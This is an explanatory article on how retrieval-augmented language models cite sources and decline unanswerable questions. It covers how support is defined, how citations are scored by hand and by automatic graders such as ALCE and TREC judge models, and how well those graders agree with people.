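# Citation faithfulness and negative rejection in retrieval-augmented language models

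## How a model answers from retrieved documents, and how it can fail

A large language model writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and it stops learning new facts when training ends. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gets around that limit by searching for documents for each question and adding them to the model's input. Chatbots that search the web and tools that answer questions about court decisions or medical papers work this way. Most of them add citations to their answers.

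Two of the properties researchers use to judge these systems concern how the answer relates to the documents. Citation faithfulness is whether a cited source supports the claim attributed to it. Negative rejection is whether the system declines to answer when none of the documents supports an answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the second term in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which presents RGB, a set of test questions for RAG systems. "Negative" documents are the ones that lack the answer, and "rejection" means declining to answer. Neither property measures whether an answer is true, since a source can support a false claim and a model can state a true fact that none of its documents contains.

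### From the question to the cited answer

One of the RGB questions is "Which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics?" The answer is Norway, with 37.

A RAG system would first send this question to its retriever, the component that searches either the web or a collection prepared beforehand. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAG under that name, used Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One neural network turned every passage into a vector, a list of numbers that serves as coordinates for the passage's meaning, and a second network did the same for the question. To score a passage, the retriever multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. If the question's vector were (2, 1), a passage at (3, 1) would score 2×3 + 1×1 = 7, and a passage at (1,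 2) would score 4. Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The retriever then returns the few passages with the highest scores.

A retriever that ranks passages by score returns the top ones even if none of them is useful. The Wikipedia copy that Lewis and colleagues used dates from December 2018, so it could not have contained the results of the 2022 Winter Olympics. If asked about those results, the retriever would still have returned its highest-scoring passages, probably ones about the 2018 Games in Pyeongchang, which match the question in almost everything except the year. Live web search makes this problem less common but doesn't eliminate it, because search engines often fail to return a document containing the answer, as Chen and colleagues note.

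Next, the system joins the question and the passages into a single text, called the prompt. The passages make up the model's context. Builders usually add instructions to the prompt. Chen and colleagues, for example, told each model to answer if the documents contained the answer, and otherwise to reply with a set sentence about insufficient information.

The original design of Lewis and colleagues was a little different. In one version, their model worked out its answer separately for each passage and then pooled the results, with more weight on the passages that the retriever had scored highly:

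probability of an answer = sum, over the passages, of (weight of the passage × probability of the answer given that passage)

If two passages have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an answer with a probability of 0.6 given the first and 0.1 given the second has an overall probability of 0.7×0.6 + 0.3×0.1 = 0.45. The weights only compare the passages with one another, and they add up to one even if every passage is useless.

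In the last step, the system writes the answer, with citations after the claims they are meant to support. Some systems write the citations along with the text. Others finish the answer first and only then look for documents that match it (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*).

Current commercial products follow the same outline but give the model more freedom. According to OpenAI's November 2026 developer documentation, the model can decide whether to search at all. Its reasoning models can also open pages, look for text within them and refine their searches as they read. Inline citations appear by default, but they cover only the most relevant sources, and the full list of pages the model consulted is often longer.

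Anthropic's *Citations*, the guide to a feature of the company's Claude models, describes a finer-grained method. Software splits each document into sentences, and each passage of the answer can link to the exact sentences meant to support it. In a May 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic guaranteed that these links are valid pointers to the documents, which rules out citing a document that does not exist. The guarantee does not cover whether the cited sentence supports the claim. Some claims may also have no link, so developers who use the feature to extract data have to check that each value came with a citation.

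### Parametric memory

The facts a model learns in training are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Augenstein (2026) calls this parametric knowledge in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Lewis and colleagues called it parametric memory, a term still in use.

This memory stays active when the model receives passages. The model computes each next word from the prompt and the weights together, so a passage makes some continuations more likely without ruling out the rest. Lewis and colleagues observed the influence of both documents and weights within a single sentence. Their model was writing a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway using documents about his novels. One document strongly influenced the start of the title *The Sun Also Rises*, but its influence faded after the first word because the weights were enough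 to finish the title. When the researchers gave the words "The Sun" to a comparable model without documents, it also completed the title.

Completing a title does no harm, but problems arise when a model's memory and the retrieved passage disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match still has Argentina as champions in its weights. Given a passage about the final, the model may answer from either the passage or its memory. Researchers study such conflicts with very blunt prompts, such as one that states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Which source the answer follows depends on the model, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that it can also depend on how the question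 is phrased. Augenstein writes that when and how models use or ignore their context "is still poorly understood".

Developers normally want a model to rely on current documents over outdated memory, but as Fouilhé and colleagues observe, someone can also plant false text in a prompt, and then the model's memory is more reliable.

A model's memory can contradict the retrieved documents, and it can also supply an answer they lack. Lewis and colleagues found that their system sometimes answered correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. They listed this as an advantage of a model that composes its answers over one that can only copy them from a document. By the standard of negative rejection, the same behaviour is a failure. The two judgements assume different purposes for the system. Someone who wants a quick fact is worse off when the system withholds a correct answer. A nurse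 who asks about her own hospital's dosing rules needs an answer from the hospital's documents, and she can't tell by looking at an answer from memory whether it is current or years out of date. For a system that cites its sources, the stricter standard seems the better default, because citations are meant to let readers check an answer, and they can't check one from memory against documents that don't contain it.

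### Four outcomes

Whether the passages support an answer is one matter, and whether the system gives an answer is another. Crossing them yields four outcomes:

| | The system answers | The system declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The passages support an answer** | Answer with evidence available | False refusal |
| **The passages do not support an answer** | Missed refusal | Correct refusal |

Negative rejection applies only to questions whose retrieved passages don't contain an answer. The model should refuse to answer these questions, and any other response counts as a missed refusal, even if it is true.

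Citation faithfulness applies to each claim a system makes when it answers. A citation can be unfaithful even when the retrieved passages contain the right evidence. Suppose one passage contains the 2022 medal table and another describes the opening ceremony. A system that correctly answers "Norway" but cites the ceremony passage fails the check because that passage doesn't support the answer.

Neither citation faithfulness nor negative rejection accounts for false refusals, in which a system declines a question it could have answered from its passages. A system that declined every question would never miss a refusal or cite a bad source, but it would be useless. Tests of either property therefore also need to measure how often the system falsely refuses.

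Replies do not always fit a single category. A system might decline a question by saying that its passages give no figures for 2022, then offer the 2018 medal table with a citation. That reply still makes claims that someone can check.

### Germany's 31 medals

Chen and colleagues gave the Olympics question to ChatGLM2-6B, a small model from 2023, along with passages that did not contain the answer. The model should have declined, but it answered that Germany had won the most medals, 31 in all, and broke the total down into 14 gold, 14 bronze and 31 silver.

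The numbers in the breakdown add up to 59, not 31. Chen and colleagues trace the model's information to the 2018 Winter Olympics, where Germany did win 31 medals: 14 gold, 10 silver and 7 bronze. But Norway won the most medals that year, with 39. In 2022 Germany won 27.

The model referred only vaguely to "the document", but suppose it had cited one of the retrieved passages after every claim, and that passage gave Germany's results from Pyeongchang. Someone checking each claim separately would find that the passage supports the figures of 31 medals and 14 golds, but not the silver and bronze figures. The passage also wouldn't support the claim that Germany won the most medals at the 2022 Games, because it covers different Games.

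The cited passage supports the medal total only because the sentence, read alone, gives no year. If the checker adds the year from the question, the claim becomes "Germany won 31 medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics", which the passage does not support. The verdict on the citation therefore depends on how much of the surrounding conversation the checker uses to interpret the sentence.

If the answer contained only its one sound sentence, that Germany won 31 medals, and correctly dated it to 2018, the citation would be faithful by any definition. The reader still would not know who won the most medals in 2022. A citation check would not show that the system should have declined to answer, because it compares a claim with a passage rather than the question with the whole context.

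Comparing the answer with an answer key would not be a safe substitute. Norway won the most medals in both years, so if the model had confused the years in the same way but read a full 2018 medal table correctly, it would have answered "Norway" and been marked right.

### What readers stand to lose

A conventional search engine sends people to the original pages to judge for themselves, whereas a system that composes its own answer processes the pages for them and selects a few references to support the answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, argue that references therefore matter more to people's trust in AI answers than they do in ordinary search. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, value references because they let readers easily check any statement against its source.

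That value depends on readers checking the references, and people seldom open them, as Ouyang and Narechania observed when they watched students use such systems. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of which AI answers people prefer, suggests that the mere presence of citations may sway users even when the cited pages do not support the claims.

An unsupported citation can therefore be worse than none, because it lends a claim the authority of a source that does not support it. Liu and colleagues describe this as a "facade of trustworthiness". They point out that people tend to ask about things they do not know, and that readers with little background in a subject will struggle to pick out the unsupported statements in a fluent answer. For example, someone who asks which country won the most medals in 2022 has no particular reason to doubt the wrong answer, Germany.

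Readers who do check a citation spend time finding the relevant lines in the source and, if those lines don't fully support the claim, searching again on their own. Wallat and colleagues single out law and medicine, where misplaced trust can do serious damage and the documents are so complex that even a reader who opens the source may not notice that it doesn't fully support the claim.

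## What it means for a source to support a claim

Much of the research on citations builds on a definition of support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), proposed in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin et al., 2021; journal version 2023). Under AIS, a source supports a claim if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [claim]." For example, the medal table from the 2022 Winter Olympics supports the claim that Norway won 37 medals at those Games, but an article about the opening ceremony does not.

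Under the definition, whether a source supports a claim depends only on what the two texts say, not on how the system arrived at the claim. Wallat and colleagues call this support citation correctness, and they call a citation faithful only if the document also had a causal influence on the answer.

### Restating the sentence

Many sentences make sense only in the conversation around them. Suppose a user asks which country won the most medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, and a system replies, "Norway. It won 37, and 16 of them were gold." Nobody can check "It won 37" against a source without knowing what "it" is and what it won 37 of. In AIS, annotators therefore work out what a sentence means in context before they compare it with the source. Here the restated claim is "Norway won 37 medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics, and 16 of those medals were gold." Restating a claim can reverse the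 verdict. A page about the 2018 Games supports "Germany won 31 medals," but it no longer supports the claim once the annotator adds the year 2022.

Some evaluations skip the restatement. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how human judges and a language model graded answers from 45 entries to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The model received one sentence and one cited passage at a time. One sentence about Taylor Swift began "This relationship inspired her song", so the model had to infer from the passage which relationship was meant. This was easy because the passage discussed the singer John Mayer and the song. If the passage had covered several relationships, the model could have checked the wrong claim.

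### Full, partial and no support

AIS is a binary judgment. Liu and colleagues used it to decide whether all the citations in a sentence together support it. They graded single citations on three levels: full support if the source backs all the information in the sentence, partial support if it backs some, and no support if it backs none. A passage that gives Norway's total of 37 medals but no breakdown partially supports the restated claim that Norway won 37 medals, 16 of them gold.

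Other studies use the same three labels but define them differently. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), the instructions for the judge model define full support as support for *most* of the statement, although they also require nearly identical wording. *SemanticCite* (2025) uses "partially supported" for claims whose core is in the source but which omit important qualifications. *InsightRAG* (2026) applies that label to claims that overstate the source, and includes both fully and partially supported claims in its overall support rate. An exaggerated claim can therefore fail under AIS but count as supported in *InsightRAG*.

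The three-grade scheme of Liu and colleagues also gives the same label to a source that contradicts the whole claim and one that is irrelevant to it. The difference matters to readers, because a medal table showing Norway with 35 is a reason to doubt the figure of 37, while an article about the ceremony is no evidence either way. *Where did you get that?* (2025) has annotators record separately whether a source refutes the statement. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a scale from −1 for a fully refuted claim to 1 for a fully supported one, with 0 for sources that neither support nor refute the claim.

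Thakur and colleagues found that people and the judge model disagreed mainly about partial support. This isn't surprising, because "some of the information" can mean anything from one small detail to all but one.

### Truth, relevance and source quality

Annotators for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* assumed that the source sentences were true and then judged whether the claim must also be true. Researchers call this entailment. Entailment is a little stricter than AIS, because an ordinary reader may accept that a claim is true "according to the source" when the source makes it nearly certain but doesn't guarantee it.

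When we judge support, we only suppose that the source is true, so a false source can support a false claim. A forged medal table with Germany at the top fully supports the claim that Germany won the most medals. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues chose questions that the model could mostly answer from memory, retrieved documents for them, and replaced the right answers in the documents with wrong ones. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly with no documents and 9% with the altered ones, even though the prompt warned that documents might contain errors. If it had cited the altered documents, many of those wrong answers would have had faithful citations.

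A source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, and cites a document about how good Berlin's night-life is. The document is about the right city and contains the word "Berlin", but it has no information about capitals. GPT-4o, the judge model in the TREC comparison, sometimes made the same mistake. It rated passages as partial support when they shared a theme with the sentence but backed none of it.

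A source can also support a claim but be a poor choice. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, describe an answer about Newton's first law that cites the script of a science-fiction film. The script does support the statement about inertia, so the citation passes under AIS, just as a citation to a physics book would. Xu and colleagues instead want evaluators to look at all the passages the system had and mark a citation down if a more credible source was among them. By the same reasoning, a citation that only partly supports its claim earns some credit if no other passage would have been better.

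They are right that readers are better off with the physics book. But if one score combines support with quality, a low score could mean either that the source doesn't back the claim or that it backs the claim but isn't very credible. Someone deciding whether to trust the system needs to know which, so it seems better to record support and quality separately.

### What a human author would have cited

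In *CiteGuard*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead count a citation as correct if it matches the one a human author would have included in the same text. Their main test uses 130 excerpts from computer science papers, each with one citation removed, and the system has to find the missing paper.

Their reason is that judge models are poor at assessing support in specialist writing. When they gave GPT-4o real claims from papers and the abstracts of the works cited, it accepted only 16–17% of the correct citations, and with full texts it accepted 36–38%. It often rejected good citations because it lacked knowledge of the field or because the claim and the source used slightly different terms.

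This is a good argument against trusting that judge, but it doesn't show that matching the author's citation is a better measure of support. Authors have other reasons to cite a paper, such as crediting whoever introduced a method, and several papers may support the same sentence equally well. People who attempted the task found the original citation only 69.2% of the time. Choi and colleagues also asked annotators which of the system's alternative suggestions gave evidence at least as strong as the original. The GPT-4o version of their system matched the original citation in 45.1% of cases and a citation the annotators accepted in 62.9%, so the stricter count had marked many good citations as errors.

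Human authors also cite sources that don't support what they write. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* found that the cited sources failed to support about 27% of the claims it examined in the main text of Wikipedia articles. A system that imitated those citations perfectly would sometimes cite sources that don't support its claims.

### Hard cases

Suppose a table lists 16 gold, 8 silver and 13 bronze medals for Norway but gives no total. Any reader can add the three figures, so the table supports the claim that Norway won 37 medals. To check the claim that Norway's total fell by about 5% between 2018 and 2022, the reader also needs the 2018 total of 39 and has to calculate (39 − 37) / 39 = 0.051. The figures support this claim too, but a reader may not see that without being shown the calculation. Xu and colleagues would exempt some calculations from citation. Their example is a sentence giving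 the calories in an Oreo without its filling, calculated from figures earlier in the answer. The exemption is reasonable as long as the earlier sentences state those figures and cite them.

The 5% claim may also need two sources, one for each year. Liu and colleagues give a simpler example: "Health benefits of cycling include improved cardiovascular health and lowered cholesterol levels." One source mentions only cardiovascular health and the other only cholesterol. Each partially supports the sentence, and together they support it fully. Evaluators have to consider the sources together to see this. TREC let systems cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but to save money, Thakur and colleagues had only the first one judged. A sentence like the one about cycling would therefore have scored partial support at best.

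Two sources can together support a claim even when neither supports any part of it alone. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, imagine one text that names Alice as Bob's mother and another that states that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Together, the texts establish that Bob was born in New York. A judge who saw either text alone could fairly answer "no support", so combining the two separate verdicts would make the claim appear unsupported. Joren and colleagues do not, however, let the reader supply missing facts. A text that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born.

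A claim can also be more certain than its source. Before Apple announced its Vision Pro headset, news articles reported a prediction that it would be called Reality Pro. One of the models that Chen and colleagues tested read such an article and answered that, according to the document, the headset's name *is* Apple Reality Pro. The article does not support that answer, because it reports only what someone expected. It would fully support the claim "A journalist expected the name to be Reality Pro", even after the prediction turned out to be wrong.

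Quotations can lose their qualifiers in a similar way. For example, a columnist might write that Norway is "the greatest winter sports nation, if you count medals per head", and an answer might quote her as calling Norway "the greatest winter sports nation". The claim fails under AIS because she made it only on a condition. A program that searched for matching words would accept it, since every quoted word is in the column.

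The sentence about Taylor Swift's song is less clear-cut. The cited article presents "Dear John" as a song about her break-up with Mayer, but adds that Swift would not confirm it was about him. The answer omitted that detail and stated that the relationship inspired the song. Both the human judge and GPT-4o rated the sentence fully supported. They were probably right under the definition, since the article's writer does make the connection. But a fully supported claim can still leave out information that matters to whether readers should believe it, such as Swift's refusal to confirm the connection.

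Background knowledge complicates judgments of support because no one can read without it. Joren and colleagues hold that the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish that Ali lives in France, because there is also a Paris in Texas. They accept the conclusion if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, but a reader must still know that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas. A judge therefore can't fully follow an instruction to use no outside knowledge, such as the one in *InsightRAG*. In practice, it has to rely only on knowledge that ordinary readers share.

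In medicine, the line between full and partial support is hard to draw. The annotation guidelines in *MedCite* (2025) treat a source about a class of treatments as at most partial support for a claim about one treatment in that class. For example, a source about statins, a group of cholesterol-lowering drugs, would at most partially support a claim about atorvastatin, which is a statin. A doctor may think the source fully supports the claim because they know atorvastatin is a statin, but most patients don't know that. Even a doctor can't assume that every finding about statins applies to each drug in the class, which is a good reason for the stricter rule.

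Knowing about a topic can also mislead a judge. One TREC answer stated that Taylor Swift began dating Harry Styles soon after she broke up with Conor Kennedy. A human judge rated the claim as fully supported by the cited passage, but Thakur and colleagues reviewed the passage and found no support for it. They suspect that judges in such cases rely on what they remember about the topic.

The last difficulty is working out which claim a citation belongs to. Wallat and colleagues give the question "how long was gabby in a coma in the choice" and an answer that reads, without its citations, "In the novel the choice, Gabby is in a coma for three months." The system put citations after "novel" and after the title, but none after "three months". If an evaluator checks each citation against only the part of the sentence it is attached to, the first claim, restated in full, is presumably that *The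 Choice* is a novel. The cited documents may well support that, but the user hadn't asked about it. If the evaluator instead checks each citation against the whole sentence, as Liu and colleagues do, the same documents have to support the three-month coma, so the same citation can pass one check and fail the other.

### From a citation to a reason to believe

A reader who trusts an answer because it has citations is relying on an argument like this one:

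1. The source supports the claim.
2. The reader can check that it does.
3. The source is sound, meaning that it is accurate on this point.
4. So the claim deserves belief.

The first and third premises are enough to make the claim true. The second matters because it lets the reader check whether the first holds instead of trusting the system.

A reader's doubts about whether a source supports a claim and whether the source is accurate add up. If the reader is 90% sure of each, and the two are independent, the chance that both hold is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The claim could still be true if one of them fails, but the citation would no longer be the reason to believe it.

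The hard cases show how the first premise fails, and a published support rate can hide those failures. *Peerify* (2026), which checks reviewers' claims about scientific papers, gives the example of a reviewer who writes that a method beats all its rivals when the paper shows that it beats most of them. *Peerify* labels this partial support. A reader who sees only a combined figure for full and partial support would not know how many claims were only partly supported.

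The second premise fails if the reader can't get the source. Choi and colleagues found that PDFs of scientific papers were often unavailable or hard for their software to read. *InsightRAG* marks a reference as unsupported if nobody can verify it, which protects readers but treats a missing document as a bad citation. Even when readers have the text, they can miss the evidence in it. The TREC passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long, but trained judges still overlooked statements in the middle or at the end. One judge found no support for the claim that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages.

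Checking a citation does little to establish the third premise, since a forged table and a real one can support the same claim equally well. The reader needs other evidence about the source, such as who produced it and how they know. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes a tool for examining the evidence behind AI answers, which separates sources that present their own evidence from sources that pass on someone else's. If the cited page only repeats another page, the reader has to ask the same questions about that page. The tool's labels are a rough guide at best. A doctoral student who reviewed them found original data or results in only 36.4% of the excerpts labelled as first-hand support. Another 40% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation, which sometimes counts as first-hand evidence.

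Readers can seldom confirm that a source is accurate on the exact point, so they settle for one that is generally reliable. This doesn't guarantee the conclusion, because another reliable source may disagree. A system might retrieve two respected medical reviews that reach opposite conclusions and cite only one. A reader who finds the claim in the cited review and has good reason to trust its authors can still end up more confident than the evidence allows. An evaluator who follows Xu and colleagues and looks at everything the system retrieved would see the other review. Users often can't, because commercial search tools such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot show them only the sources that the answer cites, as Xu and colleagues point out.

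## How citations are scored

Liu and colleagues turned judgments of individual citations into two scores, which later benchmarks have adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of its citations that help support the sentences they are attached to. An answer that cites many irrelevant pages alongside the ones that support each sentence would have high recall but low precision.

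### Scoring by hand

To calculate recall, the annotators excluded sentences that need no source, such as a system's remarks about itself or a question to the user. They kept every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They then judged whether the citations in each remaining sentence, taken together, fully supported it.

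citation recall = sentences fully supported by their citations ÷ sentences that need a source

For precision, they graded each citation as full, partial or no support:

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, F is the number that fully support their sentence, and P is the number of partially supporting citations that count. A partially supporting citation counts only if the sentence's citations together fully support the sentence and none of them does so alone. Both citations in the sentence about the benefits of cycling therefore count, but they would not if the sentence also cited a page covering both benefits.

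Liu and colleagues also combine the two measures into a single number, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5.

Annotators needed about four minutes to judge each answer with citations. Three people judged the same 250 answers to check consistency, and pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgment. Human scoring is therefore fairly consistent, but too slow for developers who want to rescore a system after every change.

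### ALCE

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) automated citation scoring in a benchmark, ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation). A 2025 survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted nine studies that had reused it.

ALCE uses a natural language inference (NLI) model called TRUE instead of annotators. Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, TRUE outputs 1 if it predicts that the premise entails the hypothesis and 0 if not. To calculate recall, ALCE joins all the passages that a sentence cites into one premise and uses the sentence as the hypothesis. The sentence passes if it has at least one citation and TRUE outputs 1.

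TRUE has no output for partial support, so Gao and colleagues needed another way to find citations that contribute nothing. They call a citation irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- The cited passage alone does not entail the sentence.
- The sentence's other citations still entail it without that passage.

A citation earns credit for precision if its sentence passed the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant.

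Suppose a system gives this answer about the Winter Olympics:

1. Norway won 37 medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics. (Cites the 2022 medal table.)
2. Norway won more medals than any other country at both the 2018 and 2022 Winter Olympics. (Cites the 2018 and 2022 medal tables.)
3. Norway won 16 gold medals at the 2022 Winter Olympics. (Cites an article about the opening ceremony.)
4. Beijing hosted the 2022 Winter Olympics. (Cites nothing.)

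The first two sentences pass the recall test, so recall is 2/4. Of the answer's four citations, the one in sentence 1 counts toward precision because it supports its sentence by itself. In sentence 2, neither table is enough by itself, but removing either would leave the sentence unsupported, so both count. The citation in sentence 3 does not count because its sentence failed the recall test. Precision is therefore 3/4, and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6. Gao and colleagues report recall and precision separately, but later work such as *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines them into F1.

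If sentence 2 also cited the ceremony article, that citation would be irrelevant, because it does not support the sentence and removing it changes nothing. Recall would stay at 2/4, but precision would fall to 3/5. A second copy of the medal table in sentence 1 would not be penalized, because each copy supports the sentence alone. Gao and colleagues allow this deliberately, since human authors often cite several sources for an important claim.

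The test goes wrong when partial sources overlap. Suppose sentence 2 cites both tables and a news report that Norway won the most medals in 2022. ALCE would reject the report as irrelevant because the two tables are enough to support the sentence. It would also reject the 2022 table because the report and the 2018 table are enough. Yet removing both rejected sources would leave the sentence unsupported. Liu and colleagues' rule would accept all three citations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE wrongly marks down some partial support. They tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, but the results were poor.

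### The same answer under other rules

The TREC 2024 evaluation by Thakur and colleagues gives 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Because the judges looked only at the first citation in each sentence, sentence 2 earns 0.5. The answer's total of 1.5 points, divided by the three sentences with citations, gives a weighted precision of 0.5. Dividing the total by all four sentences gives a weighted recall of 0.375.

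RAGTIME, another TREC track, is stricter. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) counts a sentence as supported only if *each* cited document fully supports it alone. Only sentence 1 passes. This rule simplifies the work of assessors, who have 25,032 sentence-document pairs to judge, but it fails sentences that properly combine two sources. A system could pass more easily by splitting sentence 2 into one sentence per year.

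The terms can also mislead. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses "citation precision" for the share of citations that match a reference list. This is closer to Choi and colleagues' author matching than to a test of whether the cited sources support the claims.

### What automatic graders do

An automatic grader first has to divide the answer into units. ALCE uses sentences, as do Liu and colleagues, who point out that there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. But a sentence can contain several claims. Xu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that contrasts a network hub, which repeats everything it receives, with a switch, which can direct traffic. The cited passage supports only the part about hubs. The sentence's recall is 0 if it is scored as a whole and 1/2 if its two claims are scored separately.

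Splitting sentences into claims gives a more informative score, but the result depends on who does the splitting. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) needed a second round with fixed claims to compare verdicts fairly, because researchers who selected their own claims often chose different ones from the judge model. Splitting also weights sentences by their number of claims, so a sentence with five claims counts five times as much as a sentence with one.

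Next, the grader compares each unit with its source. Many NLI models accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, far fewer than a typical web page contains. In *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (2024), Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues therefore cut pages into chunks of up to 150 words. They used the probability that TRUE assigned to "1" as the score, a method they call AutoAIS.

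Three of AutoAIS's mistakes show where NLI models have difficulty. The first statement was that some people think athletes should be allowed performance-enhancing drugs. The source chunk referred only to "the same drugs", and AutoAIS scored it 0.055, although a person had judged it to be full support. The second statement contained two claims about love, and the source supported only one. A person judged this to be partial support, but AutoAIS scored it 0.0004. The third statement cited a page about carpal tunnel syndrome that discussed treatment without surgery but did not mention the treatments in the statement. A person judged this to be no support, but AutoAIS scored it 0.52, apparently because the topics were so similar.

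A judge model can read longer passages and follow instructions about partial support. The TREC instructions for GPT-4o described the three labels and asked for a label with no explanation. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also give the judge examples annotated by people, which they found substantially improved its verdicts. None of these graders can determine whether the system took the claim from the source, because they are given only the finished text.

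### Agreement with people

Gao and colleagues hired annotators to score answers from three systems on 100 sampled questions. ALCE's verdicts matched the annotators' 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Because agreement can be high by chance when most verdicts are the same, they also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.698 for recall and 0.525 for precision. ALCE's test for irrelevant citations was its weakest part, as annotators agreed with only 66.1% of its flags.

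ALCE's average scores for whole systems were much closer to the human scores. On one set of questions, annotators gave ChatGPT's answers a recall of 74.7%, and ALCE gave them 75.3%. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel out over enough sentences, so a benchmark can rank systems well even if its grader is too unreliable to judge a single citation.

Partial support is harder for NLI models to identify. Zhang and colleagues tested several graders on 12,681 statement-citation pairs labelled by Liu and colleagues' annotators. For any two labels, they measured how often a grader gave the better-supported pair the higher score, with 50% equal to guessing. AutoAIS scored 92.6% for full against no support, 82.3% for full against partial, and 73.9% for partial against none. The weaker result on partial support fits the example about love, where an NLI model gave a half-supported statement a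 score near zero. BERTScore, which only measures how similar two texts are, did better than AutoAIS at telling partial support from none, with 78.7%. GPT-3.5, an early judge model, scored between 52% and 58% on all three comparisons, but that result is weak evidence about its successors.

TREC 2024 provides the largest comparison between people and a judge model, with almost 11,000 human verdicts on 45 systems. For 22 topics, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o gave the same label as they did 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the humans. For another 14 topics, the humans saw GPT-4o's label first, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that increase may have come from people deferring to GPT-4o's label, but the topics also differed, so it is hard to say how much.

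Thakur and colleagues then had a new human judge label 537 of the pairs on which GPT-4o and the original judges disagreed. On pairs from the topics judged from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time, with the original judge 31% of the time, and with neither 18% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that a judge model can replace human judges. The result does show that the original human labels were unreliable, but it depends on one person, who still rejected GPT-4o's label in about half of the cases, and it can't reveal mistakes that GPT-4o and the original judges shared.

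Despite this disagreement, GPT-4o and the humans ranked the 45 systems similarly. The correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was above 0.79, which means they put roughly nine in ten pairs of systems in the same order. A judge that is too generous to every system by a similar amount can still rank them correctly, but it will overstate how often they cite properly.

Later results vary widely with the task:

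| Study | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 15 researchers and a judge model, 80 claims | 69% on whether a claim had full support, 75% on single citations |
| *Verified Misguidance* (2026) | Three annotators and GPT-4o mini, 200 samples for each of five classification tasks | kappa of 0.79 to 0.88 |
| *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) | A legal expert and a judge model, on Chinese legal reports | kappa of 0.82 |
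| *Averaging Bias* (2026) | One annotator and several judge models, 492 sentences from summaries | 86% to 90% for the best judge, as low as 71% for the weakest |

The two high kappas measure agreement on more than support. The legal figure also includes whether the cited law or case exists, which is probably easier to judge. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* tested support directly, and the judge model was the more lenient party in 85% of the disagreements. But Choi and colleagues found GPT-4o far too strict on scientific papers. A judge validated on one kind of text may therefore make quite different errors on another.

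Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that when several models apply different thresholds for support, a majority vote doesn't show which threshold is right. In the TREC data, a second model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o far more (a kappa of 0.60) than with the original human judges (−0.20) on the disputed pairs from the topics judged from scratch. Models can therefore share a bias that a vote among them would not remove.

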